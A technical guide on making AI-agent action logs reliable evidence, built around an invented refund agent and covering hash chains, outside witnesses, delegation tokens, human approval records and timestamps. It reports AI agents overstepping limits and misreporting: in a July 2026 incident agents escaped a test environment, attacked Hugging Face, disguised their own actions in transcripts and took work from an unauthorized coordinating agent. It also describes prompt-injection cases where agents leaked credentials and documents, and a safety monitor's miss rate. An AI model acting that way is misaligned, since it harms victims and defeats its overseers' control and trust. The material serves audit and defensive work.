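The gateway should wait until the store confirms that it has saved the record, because a store can answer a test message and then fail to save. Muruaga reports that his checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases, but this excludes the time needed to write to the store. A record saved in advance may also describe a payout that never happened, for example because the gateway crashed a moment later. The post-execution record is meant to detect such cases.

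### A chain of three records

So far, nothing stops the retailer from editing a record weeks later. The usual way to make an edit visible is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. The method is older than AI agents. The IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several competing agent-record formats that use hash chains, and does not claim that chaining or signing records is new.

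A toy hash, simple enough to compute by hand, shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous record's fingerprint by 31, adds the refund in dollars, adds 1 for an approval or 2 for a denial, and divides the total by 997. The remainder is the new record's fingerprint. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Record | Decision | Previous fingerprint | Sum | Fingerprint |
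|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $620 approved | 0 | 0 + 620 + 1 = 621 | 621 |
| 2 | $700 denied | 621 | 19,251 + 700 + 2 = 19,953 | 13 |
| 3 | $900 approved | 13 | 403 + 900 + 1 = 1,304 | 307 |

Suppose an administrator changes record 2 from denied to approved. Its sum drops to 19,952 and its fingerprint to 12. Record 3 still contains 13 as the previous fingerprint, so anyone who repeats the arithmetic finds the mismatch.

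The toy version can easily miss a change. If the administrator changes "$700 denied" to "$701 approved", the sum is still 19,953. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same hash. They also need a fixed format for each record, since an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash even if nobody had tampered with the record. Sharif prescribes one such scheme, and Bindschaedler and colleagues use another.

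An edit to the last record in a chain goes undetected because there is no later record to check it against. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event. That 90 per cent detection rate would greatly overstate the protection against a dishonest operator, because the test left the hashes in later records unchanged, and an operator who controls the log can rewrite them.

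In the toy chain, the retailer deletes the denial and recalculates what follows. Record 3 becomes record 2, and its previous fingerprint is now 621:

```
31 × 621 + 900 + 1 = 20,152
20,152 - 20 × 997 = 212
```

The result is a chain of two approvals with the fingerprints 621 and 212, and it passes every check. Anyone can reseal a chain this way, because computing a hash requires no secret. If the gateway signs its records, the forger also needs the signing key, which the retailer has.

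Sharif's format has another weakness for the refund agent, because it starts a new chain with each session and the first record does not refer to any other session. If the retailer treats each customer conversation as a session, it can delete an entire conversation without recalculating any hashes. Sharif recommends storing a closing hash for each session in a separate system. A single chain for everything the gateway records would also solve the problem.

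### A witness outside the operator's control

Resealing fails to hide a change if someone else has kept a note of the chain's earlier state. Suppose an outside witness noted on 3 September that the toy chain had three records and that the latest fingerprint was 307. If the retailer presents its chain of two records ending in 212 in October, the reviewer can see that a record is missing. If the retailer invents a replacement to bring the count back to three, the third fingerprint will no longer be 307. Adding new records legitimately does not cause a false alarm, because even when the chain has reached fifty records, the reviewer can recalculate the first three and compare the result with the witness's note.

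Brian Kuan built this arrangement into halo-record, a free software package for logging what agents do. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that an operator could delete a day of embarrassing records and reseal the chain, and the file would still be consistent. The witness stores only the number of records and the latest hash, which reveal nothing about the records' content. A witness run by the operator may reassure the operator but proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to finance his work by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic above supports it.

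An outside witness solves only part of the completeness problem, although the package's own page, *halo record*, presents it as the answer. The witness can expose the removal of a record that existed at its last check. It can't detect records that the gateway never wrote, or records that were written after the last check and that the retailer deleted before the next one. If the witness checks once a day, the retailer has up to a day to rewrite events.

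A witness also prevents the retailer from keeping two versions of its log, each with a valid chain, and showing one to the auditor and the other to a customer. In a separate test of this case by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checks on a single log never detected the second version, because each version was internally consistent. Once they had published hashes of the original outside the system, they detected the second version at all ten positions where they created one.

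### Proving one record among 40,000

With a plain chain, checking a record against the witness's hash takes a lot of data. To connect the first of 40,000 records to the latest hash, the reviewer needs all 39,999 records after it. She may not want them, and the retailer may not want to hand over every customer's refund record to settle a question about one refund.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs. Suppose four records have the hashes A, B, C and D. The retailer hashes A and B together to get AB, does the same with C and D to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD together. The witness stores this final hash, called the root. To give the reviewer an inclusion proof, which shows that the third record belongs to the tree, the retailer sends her the record and two hashes, D and AB. She computes C from the record, hashes it with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the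 result with the root.

The proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. Fifteen levels of pairing cover 32,768 records and sixteen cover 65,536, so with 40,000 records the proof needs 16 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 512 bytes.

```
2^15 = 32,768 < 40,000 ≤ 65,536 = 2^16
```

An inclusion proof shows only that one record is in the tree, so the retailer could supply valid proofs for all 1,130 approvals without disclosing a denial in the same tree. The reviewer should therefore ask how many records the tree contains and account for the ones she has not seen.

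### Write-once storage and public anchoring

The retailer also has to decide where to store the records and the outside hashes. Write-once storage prevents anything from being changed or deleted before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on such storage sufficient for internal audit. It protects the records from an employee who can edit the gateway's database but doesn't control the storage. It gives an outside reviewer less assurance, because the retailer decides what to store and may run the storage itself.

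Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log. Engineers search one in their daily work, and the other accepts new records but no changes. Software compares the copies every hour or every day. Somebody other than the agent's operator should run the second copy, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. A compliance team still works for the retailer, so an outside auditor is better if the evidence is for a customer.

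Privacy law may require the retailer to erase a record that nobody is supposed to change. Sharif provides a tombstone, a stub that replaces the record but keeps its original hash, so that the next record in the chain still links to it. The stub preserves the type of action but sets the outcome to "success", even if the original was a denial. If a denied refund were replaced this way, the reviewer could no longer count it among the 70 denials. She should ask how many tombstones the log contains and why, since someone could also use them to hide a record.

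Public anchoring means publishing a hash where no single party can withdraw it. The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, collects events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each published hash depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. No event content goes onto the blockchain.

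In their main test, on artificial data, recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. From transactions on a test network, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With one record for each of its 40,000 refund requests, the retailer would publish 400 hashes in the quarter, which would cost about 92 cents on the low-cost network or $2,754 on Ethereum. These amounts are only a rough guide because network fees fluctuate.

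The size of the batch matters more to the retailer than the fee. Until a batch is full and its hash is public, an operator or intruder can still rewrite the records in it. At the researchers' assumed rate of one event per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. The retailer receives about 18 refund requests an hour, so the same batch would stay open for five and a half hours. Batches of ten would cut that to about 33 minutes and cost roughly $9 for the quarter on the cheaper network. The retailer could also publish the hash at fixed times, whether or not a batch is full.

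Anchoring also has weaknesses. The hash on the blockchain proves that a log existed, but if the retailer loses the log, nobody can recover it from the hash. The retailer can delay publication, so somebody has to watch for late or missing entries. The reviewer also needs to know in advance which account the retailer publishes from. Otherwise the retailer could publish two versions from two accounts and later show her the more flattering one.

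According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral party. They compared the alternatives on paper and did not test them side by side. Where the parties know each other and can name an auditor or a log they both accept, they think using that may be cheaper and simpler. The retailer is in that position because it has one processor and a known reviewer, either of which could hold a count and a hash.

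### A record for one refund

The invented records below cover the $900 refund. Their main fields come from Sharif's format, but here the gateway keeps one chain for all sessions. It writes the first record when it holds the request, the second when the employee decides and the third after the payout. The dots stand for the rest of each hash.

| Field | Held | Decided | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 55,702 | 55,706 | 55,707 |
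| Time of event, 3 September 2026 (UTC) | 14:02:10 | 14:09:41 | 14:09:44 |
| Recording component | Refund gateway | Refund gateway | Refund gateway |
| Agent | Refund agent, second model | Refund agent, second model | Refund agent, second model |
| Approver | None yet | Employee A-17 | Employee A-17 |
| Rule in force | Refund rule, version 3 | Refund rule, version 3 | Refund rule, version 3 |
| Record phase | Pre-execution | Pre-execution | Post-execution |
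| Outcome | Passed to a person | Approved | Processor accepted payment |
| Earlier record it relies on | None | 55,702 | 55,706 |
| Hash of the refund request | 4be1… | 4be1… | 4be1… |
| Hash of the previous record | 9c02… | e7d5… | 1ab8… |
| Reference sent with the payment | None | None | 55,706, 1ab8… |

The gateway signs each record. None of the records contains the customer's complaint or the payment key. All three contain the same hash of the request, which covers the amount and the recipient. If the agent had changed the recipient after the employee approved the refund, the third record would have a different hash.

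A reviewer finds a $900 payout in the processor's ledger with the reference 55,706 and the hash 1ab8…. She then looks up record 55,706 in the retailer's log and recalculates its hash. If it matches the hash in the ledger, the approval record existed before the payout and nobody has changed it since. The same is true of the 55,705 records before it, because each hash depends on all the earlier ones. The processor's ledger therefore provides an outside check on the retailer's log, with a new entry for each approved large refund, about twelve times a day.

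This also protects the records of denied refunds. Denials never reach the processor, but the next approved payout fixes the record of every earlier denial, so later changes to it will show. Denials after the last large payout on 30 September aren't protected this way, so the retailer should send the reviewer a final count and hash when the window closes.

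## Attributing an action to an agent, its principal and its approver

The approval record for the $900 refund lists "Refund agent, second model" and "Employee A-17". The matching hash in the processor's ledger shows that nobody has altered those names since the payout. They may still have been wrong when the gateway wrote them, because another program could have used the agent's key, or a colleague could have approved the refund at A-17's unlocked screen. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the gateway established each name.

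### What "who did it" can mean

The question "who made this refund?" contains five narrower ones, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Answer for the $900 refund | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which running copy of the agent sent the request? | Session 812, started at 13:58 | A credential issued to that process alone |
| Which model and configuration did it use? | Second model, instructions version 9, three tools | Deployment record, with hashes of the instructions and tool list |
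| On whose authority did it act? | Manager M-04, for the retailer | A token that names both the manager and the agent |
| Who approved the refund? | Employee A-17 | Sign-in record and approval record |
| Who vouches for all this? | The gateway, and the processor for the payout | The gateway's signature and the processor's ledger |

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Here the principal is the retailer, acting through the customer-service manager who puts the agent to work each morning. She gave the agent general permission to request refunds, but employee A-17 made a separate decision about this one. A record that names only the manager cannot show that anyone looked at this refund.

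*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, separates the identity of a model from those of the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. Two deployments of the same model share a model identity, even if their instructions make them behave differently. A log that records only the model's name therefore can't distinguish the refund agent from a marketing agent built on the same model. Recording only the name "refund agent" isn't enough either, because that name stayed the same when the retailer changed the model on 14 August.

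The retailer can hash the agent's instructions and tool list at the start of each session. It is usually less certain which model is running. Developers publish model cards describing a model's training and intended use, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. If the retailer rents its model over the internet, it can record the version name that the supplier returns with each answer, but the reviewer should treat that name as the supplier's claim.

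### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

Many organisations cannot answer even the first of these questions. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, the passwords programs use to call other programs. Others let an agent use an employee's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine lists shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens as obstacles to attribution, a problem illustrated by the refund agent.

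Suppose the gateway, a nightly accounting program and two finance employees all use the same key to issue refunds. The processor's ledger would then show that key against each of the six unexplained payouts, and the reviewer could not tell which user had made each one. Checking who was active at the time would only give her a list of suspects. The processor couldn't tell her either, because nobody sent it that information. If the retailer had given each user a separate key, the ledger would have distinguished them with no extra work.

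The record is more misleading if the manager lets the agent work under her account, because the log then names her as the requester of every refund. If the account can also approve refunds, the agent could approve its own requests, and the log would record a human approval each time. The manager might take the blame for the agent's mistakes, or commit fraud herself and blame the agent. Cancelling the agent's access would also lock her out.

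### Giving each running agent its own credential

Workload identity is a method of identifying running software without giving it a permanent password. SPIFFE, an open standard for this purpose, works roughly as follows:

1. The retailer's computers start a process that runs the refund agent.
2. An identity service checks facts about the process from outside, such as which machine it is on and which software package it was started from.
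3. If the facts match a rule set in advance, the service issues a signed credential with a name for the process and an expiry time, often an hour away or less.
4. The process presents the credential to the gateway, which checks the signature and expiry time and records the name.
5. Before the credential expires, the process asks for a new one and the service repeats its checks.

The agent has no lasting key to leak, and a stolen credential soon expires. The credential's short life also limits how long a thief could act under the agent's name.

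However, every copy of the agent that matches the same rule may receive the same name. To identify session 812, the gateway must also record the credential's serial number or a session number. The retailer must keep the records of which process received which credential, because without them it can't trace an expired credential's serial number to a process.

Otsuka and colleagues consider workload identity the most mature part of agent identity, but they stress that it authenticates the container, not its contents. An agent that has just obeyed instructions hidden in a customer's complaint still holds a valid credential.

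Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, handles credentials. The user's own credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine gets a token for one session, with narrower permissions, and Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's access.

An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the request's destination, which was Anthropic's own service, and not on whose behalf the request was made. The server could not distinguish the request from any other customer's. After the report, the company changed the filter to let a request through only if it carries the session's own token.

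### A chain from manager to sub-agent

Workload identity shows which process is acting, but not whom it is acting for. That information is usually in a token issued under OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Token exchange, an extension to OAuth that the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another that suits the next step.

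RFC 8693 distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token names only the manager, so the receiving service can't tell her from the agent. With delegation, the token names the manager as the subject and identifies the agent as the actor in the "act" field. The retailer should choose delegation, because impersonation hides the agent's identity just as the borrowed login did, even though its cryptography is better.

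Suppose the refund agent wants to know whether a parcel arrived and hands that job to a sub-agent, a second agent that only looks up deliveries. Three tokens come into play:

1. Manager M-04 signs in and receives a token in her own name.
2. The refund agent sends a copy of her token and its own credential to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The server checks both and returns a token for use at the gateway.
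3. The sub-agent does the same with the refund agent's token and its own credential, and receives a token for the order database.

The main contents of the third token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "manager M-04",
  "aud":   "order database",
  "scope": "read orders",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" names the current actor, and the inner "act" names the previous one. "Scope" lists what the token permits, and "aud" (audience) names the service that should accept the token.

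| Token | What it permits | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's | Reading orders, requesting refunds, changing agent settings | The server authenticated M-04's account that morning | Whether M-04 was still at the keyboard an hour later |
| Refund agent's | Reading orders, requesting refunds | The server accepted M-04's token and the agent's credential, and granted these permissions | Whether M-04 knew about this refund |
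| Sub-agent's | Reading orders | The server gave the sub-agent read-only access on M-04's behalf | What the refund agent asked for, and whether the sub-agent's answer was true |

Otsuka and colleagues' defining rule of delegation is that permissions shrink at each step, since otherwise a sub-agent could gather powers that the manager never granted. RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server decide whether to reduce permissions, so a reviewer should compare the three lists of permissions rather than assume that they shrank.

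The reviewer should also be careful with the inner "act" field. Under RFC 8693, a service may use the subject and the current actor to decide whether to allow a call, but earlier actors are for information only. The third token is signed only by the authorisation server, not by the refund agent, so the reviewer has to trust the server that the refund agent passed on the job. To check the chain, she needs the server's records of all three exchanges and an identifier that connects them.

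A record that a token was issued also doesn't show that it was used, so the gateway has to record which token came with each request. Ordinary OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief's request made with the refund agent's token would be attributed to the agent. The retailer can prevent this by tying each token to a private key that the agent must use every time it presents the token.

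### Standards for agent identity in 2026

These parts work together fairly well inside one company, where a single server issues every token, but less well when a sub-agent belongs to another company with its own server. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handled a single delegation well but that no deployed standard existed for verifying a chain of delegations.

Otsuka and colleagues describe AIMS, an IETF draft that individuals submitted to the working group on workload identity. It combines existing standards, covers an agent's life from creation to retirement and proposes credentials that carry two identities. Its security sections were still marked as unwritten. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards built on OAuth, had proposed flows in which an agent acts openly on someone's behalf. Those flows depended on asking a person for consent each time, and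 Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of requests agents make.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity that listed five areas of work but gave no instructions for implementing them. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents. That spring, neither NIST nor the IETF had a finished standard for agent identity that a retailer could claim to meet, so a reviewer had to judge the retailer's arrangement on its merits.

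Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity has to be designed from first principles, because agents can be copied, changed and restarted in ways that people cannot. This is plausible for agents that hire agents from other companies. The refund agent needs less, because a reviewer could answer most questions using a separate credential for each session and a token that names both manager and agent, which existing tools can provide.

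Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. A blend is clearly better for evidence, because a record with only the agent's identity doesn't show who authorized the agent, and one with only the user's identity, as with a borrowed login, doesn't show whether the user or the agent acted.

### What a signature establishes

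Tokens, credentials and gateway records all rely on digital signatures. A valid signature shows that someone signed exactly this data with a particular private key. It takes three further steps to get from that fact to a conclusion about a person or an agent.

The signature on the approval record matches the gateway's public key, but the reviewer has to rely on the retailer or an outside register to know that the key belongs to the gateway. She also has to trust that nobody else had the private key when the record was signed. That is harder if a thief could have copied the key and signed a record with a date before the theft.

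Identifying an agent's owner does not show what the owner intended. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A perfect log of those attempts would have recorded the correct employee, the correct agent and a valid session, and a reader might have concluded that the employee meant to leak the credentials.

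A signed statement can also be false. A gateway that wrongly records a timed-out session as an approval will still sign that entry. A receipt signed by the called service can be false too, although the service's operator has less reason than the retailer to misstate what happened.

### Evidence that a person decided

Approval by a person raises all these difficulties, and an authorised person can also approve an action without reading the request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. It also reported that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

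The 93 per cent figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Most of the commands may have been harmless, and Anthropic did not publish how many approvals were mistakes. The retailer's employees approved a similar share:

```
1,130 approved / 1,200 requests = 94.2 per cent
```

That rate could come from careful employees with mostly honest customers, or from employees who approve nearly everything unread. To tell which, the reviewer has to look at individual decisions, so the gateway has to record more than the outcome. The table compares the $900 refund with an invented approval of $1,400.

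| Field | $900 refund, Employee A-17 | $1,400 refund, Employee A-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Request held | 14:02:10 | 16:30:50 |
| Approval screen opened | 14:06:52 | 16:31:05 |
| Approved | 14:09:41 | 16:31:07 |
| Time with screen open | 169 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Displayed | Amount, recipient, order history, complaint | Amount, recipient, agent's summary |
| Opened by the employee | Complaint, delivery record | Nothing |
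| Same employee's previous decision | 31 minutes earlier | 3 seconds earlier |
| Approval limit on that date | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Without the time the screen opened, the reviewer would know only how long passed between the hold and the decision. For the $900 refund, this was seven and a half minutes, but the request spent more than half of that waiting in a queue.

The record of what the screen displayed matters as much as the timing. An employee who saw only a summary written by the agent approved the agent's description of the request, which may not match the request itself. The gateway should display the amount and recipient from the request it is holding and label any text the agent wrote. It should also save the displayed content, or a hash of it if the content is stored elsewhere, so that the retailer can't later claim the employee saw more than she did.

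The retailer needs a dated history of roles and limits, because a staff list from October doesn't show who could approve $1,400 in September. If A-22's limit had been $1,000 at the time, her approval would have been a deviation no matter how long she had considered the request. The reviewer should also check that the approver isn't the manager named in the agent's token, because a person who both sets the agent to work and approves its requests is checking her own work.

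None of these fields records whether the approver thought about the request. A screen can stay open while an employee is away from her desk, and two seconds may be enough for a duplicate charge she has already investigated. If the retailer sets a minimum time, people will learn to wait until it passes before approving. Patterns are more informative than single cases. If A-22 spends two or three seconds on every refund regardless of the amount, never opens a complaint and has never denied a request, her approvals deserve little weight.

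Fewer prompts may also produce better evidence. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84 per cent by confining Claude Code to a sandbox where most actions needed no approval. It found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. An organisation that supervises agents this way should record interruptions, because approvals will provide little evidence of that supervision.

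Anthropic also offers a mode in which a model approves the safer actions. By the company's own figures, that model lets through about 17 per cent of the actions in which the agent oversteps and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. This may still be better than relying on a tired human, but the record has to show whether the model or a person approved an action, since "approved" alone could mean either.

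### Attribution in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have had to trace records to people for decades, because a falsified test result can hurt patients. Inspectors and companies use the acronym ALCOA: records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. For the refund gateway, this means each approval record identifies one person, a reviewer can read it without the retailer's software, the gateway writes it when the decision is made, the retailer keeps the first version or a true copy, and it matches what happened.

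The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic records and signatures under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11, since 1997. Its audit-trail rule requires secure, computer-generated and time-stamped records of each operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. Since 2003 the FDA has used discretion in enforcing this rule, but the underlying manufacturing regulations still apply.

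Several other provisions would improve the retailer's approval screen:

- Each electronic signature belongs to one individual, and the company may never reassign it to someone else.
- The signed record displays the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.
- The signature is linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another by ordinary means.
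- A signature not based on biometrics uses at least two components, such as a user code and a password. During one continuous session, the signer enters both the first time and at least one for each later signature.

An employee who clicks "OK" may think she is confirming that the complaint is genuine, that the amount is correct or only that she has seen the request. A button marked "I have read the complaint and approve paying $900" makes the meaning of her approval clearer. Requiring a password for each approval makes it harder for a passer-by to approve something on an unlocked screen, though people can type passwords by reflex too.

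Under the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, employees may share a read-only account for viewing data, but not an account for actions that must be attributable to a specific person. A retailer could apply the same distinction to its agents.

Part 11 was written for human operators, and its electronic signatures stand in for handwritten ones. An agent can't sign in that sense. Its credential can show which software acted, but the retailer still has to name a person who is responsible for what it did.

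### The Hugging Face incident

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two companies had to attribute the actions of hundreds of agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
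| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring alert at OpenAI reveals unexpected agent behaviour, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended. On the second of those four days, it asked the victim about the attack without knowing that its agents were the source.

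By 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and could reconstruct the course of the intrusion. It recognised the work of an autonomous system of agents but did not know which model powered them. Its logs recorded actions and credentials, but the credentials belonged to other people.

Comparing evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the incident to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the incident. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) then attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

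METR took longer to establish how many agents had taken part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The 1,200 or so on the message board, including the 700 that joined the attack, used names they had chosen, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. It resolved this by tracing messages to transcripts, the records of what each agent had reasoned and done. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the unreleased model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

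Both companies' logs had survived well enough for this, but with gaps. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In a passage that Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reported reconstructing about 17,600 actions from logs in an outside environment that the agents had used and matching them with logs from its own platform.

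METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts. It picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so they captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity. They also gave only approximate start and end times, so METR had to estimate when each action happened.

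METR estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, in which the agent had disguised its own actions. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the contents of the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

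The agents also had trouble with attribution. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name, and some began to sign their messages. METR counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but the only link between a key and an agent was the name the agent had claimed. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

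Authority was just as unclear on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which no person had authorized to assign work. METR used AI agents for much of its analysis, and one of them described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as less concerning because the other agents had approved it. A reviewer should give such approval no weight, because agents cannot grant one another permission that they don't have themselves.

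METR relied on OpenAI for its data and for assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The link between the attack and OpenAI is better supported than the count of 700, because Hugging Face's evidence independently supports the link.

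### Pseudonymous identifiers

The names on the message board failed as identifiers because agents chose them and anyone could use them. "Employee A-17" is also a pseudonym, but the retailer assigned it, tied it to one person's login and kept a separate table that connects it to her name. The reviewer can count A-17's approvals, compare her decision times and check her limit without learning who she is. If an approval leads to a dispute, whoever keeps the table can look up her name.

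The same method works for customers. If customer C-3391 appeared in four of the six unexplained payouts, the reviewer would see a pattern that she would miss if the retailer had blacked out every name.

The code should be random. Some organisations use the hash of an employee number instead. Anyone can recover the number by hashing every number from 1 to 5,000 and seeing which result matches, although these organisations believe that nobody can reverse the hash. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this matching as long as the key stays secret.

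Each code must also always refer to the same person. If A-17 leaves and her successor inherits the code, the log no longer distinguishes between them. If the retailer deletes the table before the log, it can no longer identify the people behind the codes. The person who keeps the table should not be one of the approvers or the administrator of the gateway, since either could reassign a code after an awkward approval.

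The reviewer cannot tell from the log whether A-17 is a real person, or whether A-17 and A-22 are the same person with two accounts. She can choose a few codes and ask to see the matching personnel records on the retailer's premises, without taking copies. She should choose the codes herself, after the retailer has finalized the table.

Pseudonyms protect people less well in small groups. If three people approve large refunds and only one of them works Sundays, a colleague with the staff rota can tell who approved a Sunday refund. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymised records generally remain personal data for anyone who has reasonable means of linking them to a person, so the retailer still has to protect them. The retailer can also give each outside reviewer a different set of codes, which stops two reviewers from combining their copies to learn more about an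 employee. However, the reviewers then can't check whether the retailer told them both the same thing about A-17 unless the keeper of the table confirms which codes match.

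## Dating the record and bounding the period it covers

According to the gateway, Employee A-17 approved the $900 refund at 14:09:41 on 3 September. That time comes from the retailer's own clock and is one of five dates that a reviewer needs to distinguish.

| Date | Meaning | For the $900 approval |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the employee decided | 3 September 2026, 14:09:41, by the gateway's clock |
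| Record | When the gateway wrote the decision down | Before the payout, because the payment carries the record's hash |
| Period | The days that the claim covers | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Staleness | When the evidence stops being a guide to the agent now in use | The next change of model, rule or approvers |
| Deletion | When the retailer destroys the record | Set by its retention schedule |

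The date of an event is easy to confuse with the date it was recorded, and the time a log is kept with the period it covers. A record that the gateway wrote on 5 October about a decision on 3 September may be accurate, but it is not evidence that the decision came before the payout. A log that the retailer keeps for a year covers only three months if logging began in July.

### Bounding one record from both sides

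The retailer can prove the earliest and latest times at which the gateway could have written a record, but not the exact moment. The closer together those two times are, the better.

A trusted timestamp gives the latest possible time. The IETF set out the usual method in 2001 in a standard called RFC 3161:

1. The gateway computes the hash of the approval record, 1ab8….
2. It sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, a service that another organisation runs.
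3. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and the time together, and sends back the result, called a token.
4. The reviewer later recomputes the record's hash and checks the authority's signature.

Like the hash in the processor's ledger, a token dated 14:09:42 shows that the record existed by then, within the error of the authority's clock. Sharif's log format has an optional field for such a token, which he recommends at the two highest of his five security levels. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so a token for the last record of each hour covers everything earlier in the chain, and the retailer doesn't need one for every record.

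An entry in a public log serves the same purpose if the log records when it accepted the entry, though that time may be well after the event. Figuera advises services to send receipts to the log in the background so that the agent does not have to wait.

A record can be made early and timestamped later. Suppose the retailer promises to test its stop instruction every month. It could run the test once in July, write reports for July, August and September, and have one timestamped each month. The September timestamp would correctly show that the September report existed by then, but not that the test was run that month.

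To rule this out, the record has to contain something nobody could have known before a certain time, such as a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. Suppose a beacon publishes a number every minute, and the gateway writes the newest one into its log just before it records a decision on a large refund. Record 55,705 contains the number published at 14:09:00. Record 55,706, the approval, contains the hash of record 55,705, so neither record can have been written before 14:09:00.

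```
14:09:00   beacon publishes its number      earliest possible time
14:09:41   approval, by the gateway's clock
14:09:42   authority's timestamp
14:09:43   timestamp plus 1 second of error  latest possible time
```

The gateway therefore wrote the approval record within a span of 43 seconds, and its own stated time falls inside that span.

The beacon's number does not protect against backdating. Because the number stays public, a forger in October could copy the one for 14:09 on 3 September into a new record. The forger could not get a September timestamp for that record, so the retailer needs both bounds.

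Both bounds also depend on outsiders. An authority could sign a false time, and a beacon's operator could know the numbers in advance and pass them on. The retailer can use two authorities and two beacons, run by different organisations, so that faking either bound would take help from two of them. Even then, the bounds date only the record, and the employee may have made her decision earlier.

### Clock error and the order of events

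Suppose the payment carried no hash, and the reviewer had only two clock times to compare: 14:09:41 for the approval at the gateway and 14:09:44 for the payout at the processor. If each clock may be wrong by up to two seconds in either direction, the true gap lies between these limits:

```
3 - 2 - 2 = -1 second
3 + 2 + 2 =  7 seconds
```

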